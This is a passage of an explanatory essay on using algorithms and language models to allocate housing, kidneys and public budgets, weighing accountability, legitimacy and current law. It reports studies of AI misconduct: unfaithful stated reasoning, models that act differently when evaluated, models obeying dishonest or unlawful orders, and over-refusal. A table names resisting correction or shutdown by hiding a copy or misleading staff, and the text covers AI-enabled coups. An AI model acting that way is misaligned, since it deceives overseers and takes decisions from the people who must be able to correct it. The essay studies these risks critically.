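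Lazar leaves room for different levels of explanation, and Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the usual ones are inadequate. A *counterfactual explanation* tells people what would have changed the result. Household B has 66 points and needs 78 for a home, so its letter might say that it would have succeeded if it had waited another six years. The letter is correct and easy to read, but it doesn't explain why a year of waiting is worth two points or give B any grounds to argue that it should be worth more.

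Pamuk also warns that this kind of advice could give the state more control over people's lives. If a child protection program told parents what to change to keep their child, they would know how to do so, but they would have to obey even if the instructions made no sense to them. Publishing technical details, by contrast, mostly empowers the experts who can read them.

She proposes that governments justify the whole system in ordinary language, explaining how it distributes benefits and burdens, by which politically chosen standards, and who is responsible. For the housing list, the council would have to defend the two points a year in public. This is the most useful of the proposals for an allocator, but it doesn't replace the letter, because B still needs to know whether the city recorded B's waiting time correctly.

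### Are algorithms more accountable than officials?

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, points out in a CITP post that auditors can rerun a program with one field changed. They can also check that it never received an applicant's ethnicity, or compare its results for different groups. Felten argues that secrecy is an organisation's choice, not a consequence of using a computer, and that an agency with good reason to hide some details can still disclose others.

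Readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that subtle discrimination can be hard to find in machine learning, especially when the program infers a person's group from other information. Suppose 10% of majority applicants get homes but only 9% of equally needy minority applicants do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, an auditor would need about 13,500 applicants in each group, but the city's list has only 1,000 in total. Comparing outcomes under human officials would require just as many cases, though, and the auditor could not rerun the officials' decisions as they could a program's.

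The reader raised the other, more fundamental objection, that an organisation's algorithm is only as accountable to him as the organisation is. If he has no power over the organisation, knowing how it reached a decision will not help him change the decision.

Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, similarly divides accountability into information, explanation and consequences. Felten's argument is strongest on information, because a program can keep a perfect record. But a program cannot be punished, so the consequences have to fall on the people who bought, built or used it. Busuioc also notes that when software advises an official, outsiders need to examine both the advice and what the official did with it.

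The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are more optimistic about existing law. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, credits them with setting out conditions under which agencies can use machine learning and still give reasons and submit to court review. If they are right, governments need to apply the rules that already bind their agencies, rather than develop a new theory of legitimacy before they use AI.

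But those rules can require very little. Pamuk counts Coglianese and Lehr's later work among legal studies that often find minimal explanations sufficient. The Arkansas trial court objected only to the lack of proper notice. An agency can therefore obey the law and still fail the people it ranks.

### Predictions about individuals

Felten compares a program with a biased official doing the same job. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan ask whether some programs should do the job at all. They criticise using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and basing decisions about them on those predictions. They list several problems, including that people's futures are hard to predict, that the outcome in the data may not be the one officials care about, and that a good prediction may not show which action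 would help. A program might correctly predict that a man will remain homeless without showing whether he needs an apartment, a job or treatment for addiction.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, adds that checks for bias can distract from whether a tool works. His example is hiring software that scored the same video of a candidate much higher after someone digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Such a program could treat every ethnic group equally and still be useless.

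This is a serious objection to the tool in California that ranked homeless people by their predicted cost to public services. It is weaker against the American kidney formula, which uses predicted survival only to divide patients into two broad groups. It hardly applies to the city's points table, which makes no predictions.

But a ranking can raise problems even without a prediction. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two simple rules. Under strict ranking, everyone in the first category gets a resource before anyone in the second. Under weighting, each category gets a fixed share.

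Researchers compared two rules for allocating homes, using shelter data from a large North American city where refugees are more likely than other residents to be in families. With homes for only 5% of the shelter population, or 468 people, putting families first would house about 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other residents. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it means refugees are 26% more likely to get a home. Giving 70% of the places to families and 30% to single adults would reduce that relative advantage to 13%.

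Scarcity can make such comparisons look far worse. Suppose 40% of one group and 1% of another receive help, so members of the first group are 40 times as likely to get it. If a larger budget raises both rates by one percentage point, the ratio falls to about 20, but the gap is still 39 points. Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to look at the gap, while the people waiting feel the ratio. They support this with other researchers' ethnographic work, not a survey of the shelter's residents.

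The calculation shows that a program can apply a ranking without error or prejudice and still produce an unequal result that nobody voted for. It does not show that weighting is fairer. The 30% share gives single adults about 140 homes that families would otherwise have received, and a council that puts children first may reasonably reject that. Councillors have hardly authorised a result they have not seen, so they should see figures like these before they choose between the two rules.

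### Why public acceptance is not enough

*Perceived legitimacy*, people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide, is easier to measure than legitimacy itself. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich reported an online experiment in which 572 people considered EU decisions made by politicians, an AI system or both together. Participants saw the politicians' decisions as the most open to citizens. They rated the procedure and results no differently when politicians and AI decided together than when politicians decided alone, but tended to regard an AI system deciding alone as illegitimate.

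Explaining a decision seems to increase trust in some situations. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested reactions to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision affected trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, but the effects were not consistent across the two situations. Both experiments predate today's AI systems, and people may judge an imaginary refusal differently from one that makes them lose their home.

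Abiri treats legitimacy as a matter of public belief because people who think an authority is acting rightfully are more likely to cooperate with it, even when a decision goes against them. He argues that accuracy alone will not persuade people that an authority is legitimate. Social media companies gave people new ways to speak and organise, yet many users still questioned the companies' right to set the rules.

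A government should care whether people accept its AI systems. But their acceptance does not give the government a right to decide, because people can accept a decision out of ignorance or because they see no alternative. They can also reject a fair rule that takes away an advantage they are used to. An agency that treated approval as proof of legitimacy would have a reason to write reassuring explanations instead of true ones.

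The minister's telephone call shows how much the two can differ. If the call stays secret, the household in 100th place will assume that it narrowly missed a home under the published rules. It may even say in a survey that the system is fair.

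## How an AI system differs from an independent committee

A minister who wants a nine-member committee to favour one family has to win over five people, and any of them may object, resign or talk to a journalist. If a language model ranks the applicants, the minister needs only one person who can edit its prompt. Laws that insulate public bodies rely on things that programs lack, such as a term of office or a reputation to lose. Few governments yet let language models allocate public resources, so most of the evidence comes from experiments and commercial chatbots.

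### Every decision at once

Committees usually change slowly because new members join a few at a time, but a new prompt applies to every case as soon as someone saves it. In May 2025, xAI announced that someone had changed the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without authorisation. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. Users soon noticed because the replies were public. A housing applicant sees only her own result, so a similar change to the city's program could go unnoticed for months.

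The supplier can have the same effect by replacing the model and leaving the prompt unchanged. An official can compare two versions of a points table line by line, but nobody can tell whose priority has changed by reading the billions of numbers in two versions of a model. Even a little extra training can shift a model's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained one model on about 4,000 decisions that people had made about which of two patients should get a kidney. Its accuracy in predicting those people's other choices rose from 58% to 77%. The researchers wanted the model to reflect human values, but a supplier could presumably move it in another direction by picking different examples.

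An agency can avoid surprise updates by downloading a model whose developer publishes its parameters and running a fixed copy on its own computers. The copy will still reflect the choices the developer made in training. The agency, and any minister who controls it, can also alter the copy without the developer noticing.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Committee members can hide their motives, but a court can question them separately and compare their accounts. When a language model explains a decision, it generates more text, which may sound plausible without describing what caused the decision.

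In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether the reasoning a model writes before answering mentions what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer models may have different rates. But a housing model with the same fault could give weight to a note that an applicant knows the mayor, then justify its ranking by medical need.

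An auditor who reruns the program on altered files need not rely on the program's explanations. But the newest models are harder to test this way because they can detect that someone is evaluating them and behave differently, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost adds that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. The auditor would have to make the altered files indistinguishable from live ones, which is unnecessary when testing a points table.

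### Records in place of witnesses

When a committee member resigns after a minister's phone call, she alerts outsiders that something is wrong, even if she never explains why. If the same pressure leads someone to alter an AI system, its allocations change without a similar warning. An agency can replace the system, but that prospect does not deter it as the prospect of dismissal might deter an official. Investigators therefore depend on the system's records and on the people who handled it.

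Even in Canada, which publishes more than most countries, public records of AI systems may contain little about how staff use them. In November 2025 the Canadian government released a register of AI systems in federal use. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found that they described the technology but largely left out how staff use their discretion, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain results. The paper also cites research showing that responsibility becomes fragmented when different organisations develop, supply and use a system. An applicant who gets a wrong result may not be able to find out whether the model's developer, the contractor who wrote the prompt or the agency caused it.

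A longer document doesn't necessarily help the people affected. Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort visitor visa applications by risk, and has published an assessment of the algorithm's impact. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the assessment with discussions among applicants on Reddit. Applicants were still swapping stories about their cases to work out how the department decided. The assessment had not given them what they needed to understand a refusal, though people who post on Reddit may be more confused or frustrated than most.

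### Friction against abuse

In The Regulatory Review, Livermore argues that liberal democracy depends on *friction*, his term for the resistance of officials and judges to a government's orders. He fears what he calls *algoarchy*, a state in which algorithms have eliminated the opportunities for this resistance. He doesn't think having an employee approve each result would help much, because someone clicking "approve" alone in a cubicle has nobody to argue with.

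*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this argument. In an experiment, people could delegate reporting the result of a die roll, and higher reported numbers earned more money. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, human helpers followed fully unethical instructions 25% to 40% of the time, while four language models followed them 58% to 98% of the time. General warnings against dishonesty had little effect on the models, and only very specific prohibitions worked.

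The difference grows when an order has to pass through several people. Suppose that a minister's favour needs the cooperation of five officials, each with a 40% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five comply is:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.01

The order succeeds about one time in 100 with an independent committee, compared with at least 58 in 100 with a single model. Real officials copy one another and fear for their jobs, so the true figure for a ministry would be higher than one in 100. But a minister who fails with a model can reword the request and try again, and the model may have no record of the first attempt.

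Resistance can also protect patronage, as it did when Northern Irish councils refused to adopt a points system for housing and so kept houses in the hands of one party's supporters. Livermore concedes that Albania may have a good case for relying more on algorithms in procurement, because it has a recognised problem with corruption and comparing bids seems largely technical.

A slow, argumentative office can hinder a dishonest minister, but it doesn't stop its own clerks from selling places on the list. A city could remove the clerks' opportunity by having software rank the applicants. If it also required several people from different bodies to approve any edit to the software, a minister who wanted to change the ranking would still have to persuade them.

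### Kidneys given to language models

Experiments with imaginary patients suggest that giving a decision to a language model can change the policy as well as who carries it out. Dickerson and colleagues asked models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other traits. The models' choices mostly matched people's in easy cases, such as choosing the younger of two otherwise similar patients. When these traits conflicted, people tended to put age ahead of drinking habits, while many of the models put drinking habits first.

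The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In one set of 14 choices, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers depending on the model. When the researchers allowed a coin flip, people often chose it but the models rarely did. Running one model nine times would seldom produce a dissent, whereas a committee drawn from the public would probably include someone who disagreed, and its minutes might record why.

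Some of the same researchers later got the opposite result on coin-flipping. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 newer models, some in two modes, on a choice between two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had contributed to the illness by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Models that reasoned before answering did so only 9.4% of the time, and other models did so 24.7% of the time. Most chose at random, even though they held the patient who drank, smoked or took drugs about as responsible for that behaviour as people did.

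The preference for chance persisted when the researchers reworded that option as flipping a coin. They think the two studies' results differ because the patients in the later one differed only in their past behaviour, which most models would not count against them. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation, since it often acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then appealed to equal treatment. Given Anthropic's results with hints, this reasoning is only weak evidence of what caused the choice.

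Equal treatment is a defensible policy for kidneys, and many ethicists would prefer it to the majority's view. But one of the models, Llama 4 Scout, almost always favoured the patient without the harmful habit. A hospital system that switched AI suppliers could reverse its policy on personal responsibility without anyone discussing or voting on the change.

The wording of a question can matter more than it did here. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models and 150 people to judge their own shares in the same imaginary divisions of pirate treasure. Each model matched people's individual answers only 55% to 67% of the time, and larger models did no better. The study also examined the reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, their reasoning was mostly about whether it was a fair fraction or whether another pirate had done better. When asked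 whether they wanted to swap, it was about their own gain. Although the models judged shares rather than allocating them, an agency may likewise get different answers depending on whether it asks "Is this allocation acceptable?" or "Who should change places?"

### Budgets and threats

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. They ran each model six times per country and compared the results with real spending, not with ordinary people's choices. For Spain, GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9% of the budget and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 25.6%. On a budget of $390 billion, switching between those models would change pension spending by about $69 billion. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across runs with the same prompt.

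On average, the models gave pensions about a third of their real share and housing more than four times its real share. The researchers suggest that models reflect what people talk about instead of what governments are committed to pay for. But the prompt mentioned housing shortages, and the models had to fund areas such as education that the real figures largely leave out. Among the five areas with figures for both, pensions get about a quarter of the models' money and half of the real money, and the models no longer appear to underfund health. Real budgets also reflect decades of promises to pensioners, so they aren't a standard of fairness.

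Pressure can also change what a model does. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models share out tasks among 12 simulated workers of differing ability. Each task counted as a benefit to the worker who received it. They measured fairness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means everyone gets the same amount of work. Adding a threat of penalties for inequality to the prompt raised fairness by 0.08 on average in ten of the models, and by 0.23 in Claude Sonnet 4. Appeals to moral principle had much less effect. The researchers only pushed the models towards equality, so they did not test whether a threat could win favours for one worker.

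The same experiment gives a reason to prefer simple rules. On a combined score for fairness and efficiency, giving each task to the worker who had received the fewest so far beat all 20 models, and choosing workers at random beat 15 of them. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a city should at least compare a language model with its old points table before buying the model.

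### Refusing an order and resisting correction

People who want AI systems to stand up to politicians may want them to refuse unlawful or secret instructions, such as the minister's request on behalf of one family. Or they may want the systems to resist lawful correction, for example by still giving two points for each year of waiting after the council has voted for five.

| What happens | Safe response | Dangerous response |
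|---|---|---|
| A minister secretly asks for a home for one family | Refuse and record the request | Move the family up |
| The council votes for five points a year | Apply the new weight | Keep the old weight because it seems fairer |
| The council votes to shut the system down | Stop | Hide a copy or mislead the staff |
| An official orders a new weight but cites no vote | Keep the old weight and ask the council | Decide alone who has authority |

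An AI system that refuses an instruction leaves the decision with people, who can go to court or replace the system. If it resists them instead, it takes the decision away from them, and this would work just as well against a council correcting a cruel mistake as against a corrupt council.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why refusal could matter far beyond housing. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems can do their work, a small group could seize power without them, especially if the systems are secretly loyal to its leader. Systems that refuse unlawful orders would replace some of the friction that Livermore fears losing.

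Researchers have proposed *law-following AI*, which would refuse to break the law even when its user orders it to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites tests in which most models rejected over 90% of requests that openly violated the law of war. But in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a company's chief executive told AI agents to delete evidence of fraud and violence, and most did so in most runs. Two Claude models consistently refused, and one of them sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. A minister's request for a favour would probably be harder to recognise as unlawful than either of these, because it could look like a routine update to a file.

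An AI system that refuses often may still refuse the wrong requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models decline to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A system trained to distrust politicians could make the opposite mistake and treat the council's vote as improper pressure.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, shows why resistance to correction is dangerous even without a coup. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI takes over more of that work, institutions can drift away from what people want without anyone intending it. In the housing office, staff might stop learning how to assess need, and councillors might rely on the program's reports on its own performance. They could still reverse the drift as long as they can correct the program.

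Correctability has a drawback, because a legislature can lawfully pass an unjust rule. A committee might resign in protest, but a system that follows lawful instructions would immediately apply the rule to everyone. Courts and elections would have to protect people from such rules. They sometimes fail, but people can still change the system later.

### The November 2026 dispute

AI companies have begun to argue about this in public. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

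The article also quoted past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay that bears more directly on allocation, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

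Rivals objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He distinguished AI that governs from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Anthropic said it trains its model,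 Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story. Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

Both sides sell AI systems, so they have commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Amodei's distinction is useful, but allocating public resources involves both kinds of work. Checking 1,000 housing applications is a task, while deciding how much a year of waiting should count is a small act of government. A language model asked to "rank these applicants fairly" does both.

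### What current law protects

The European Union's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. Such systems must keep logs and allow human oversight, and public bodies must assess how the systems could affect people's rights. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

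The Act also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their results. This covers hackers, and perhaps contractors who exceed the terms of the job, but it does not clearly cover a minister whose own department runs the system and can lawfully change its prompt.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already generally gives people a right not to face a significant decision that a computer makes alone, although governments can pass laws with safeguards that allow such decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so an agency can't always avoid the rule by having an employee sign off.

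Britain has loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to make significant decisions by computer alone, provided they tell the people affected and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, which matters for allocating organs and social care. The act also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, which gives politicians more influence over the safeguards.

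In April 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that affect access to public services. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Their own AI officers can waive these requirements, and the guidance does not bind states such as Arkansas. A presidential order from July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral. The order restricts what developers build into a model but exempts judgments that the user prompts, so an agency can still write a partisan question.

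These laws protect applicants from some careless or unexplained decisions, and their record-keeping rules could help an investigator find a suspicious edit. None specifically forbids a minister from giving an allocation system an improper instruction, or requires the minister to publish one. That protection has to come from older law. The ruling against DOGE's humanities cuts, for example, rested on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's authority, not on any rule about AI.
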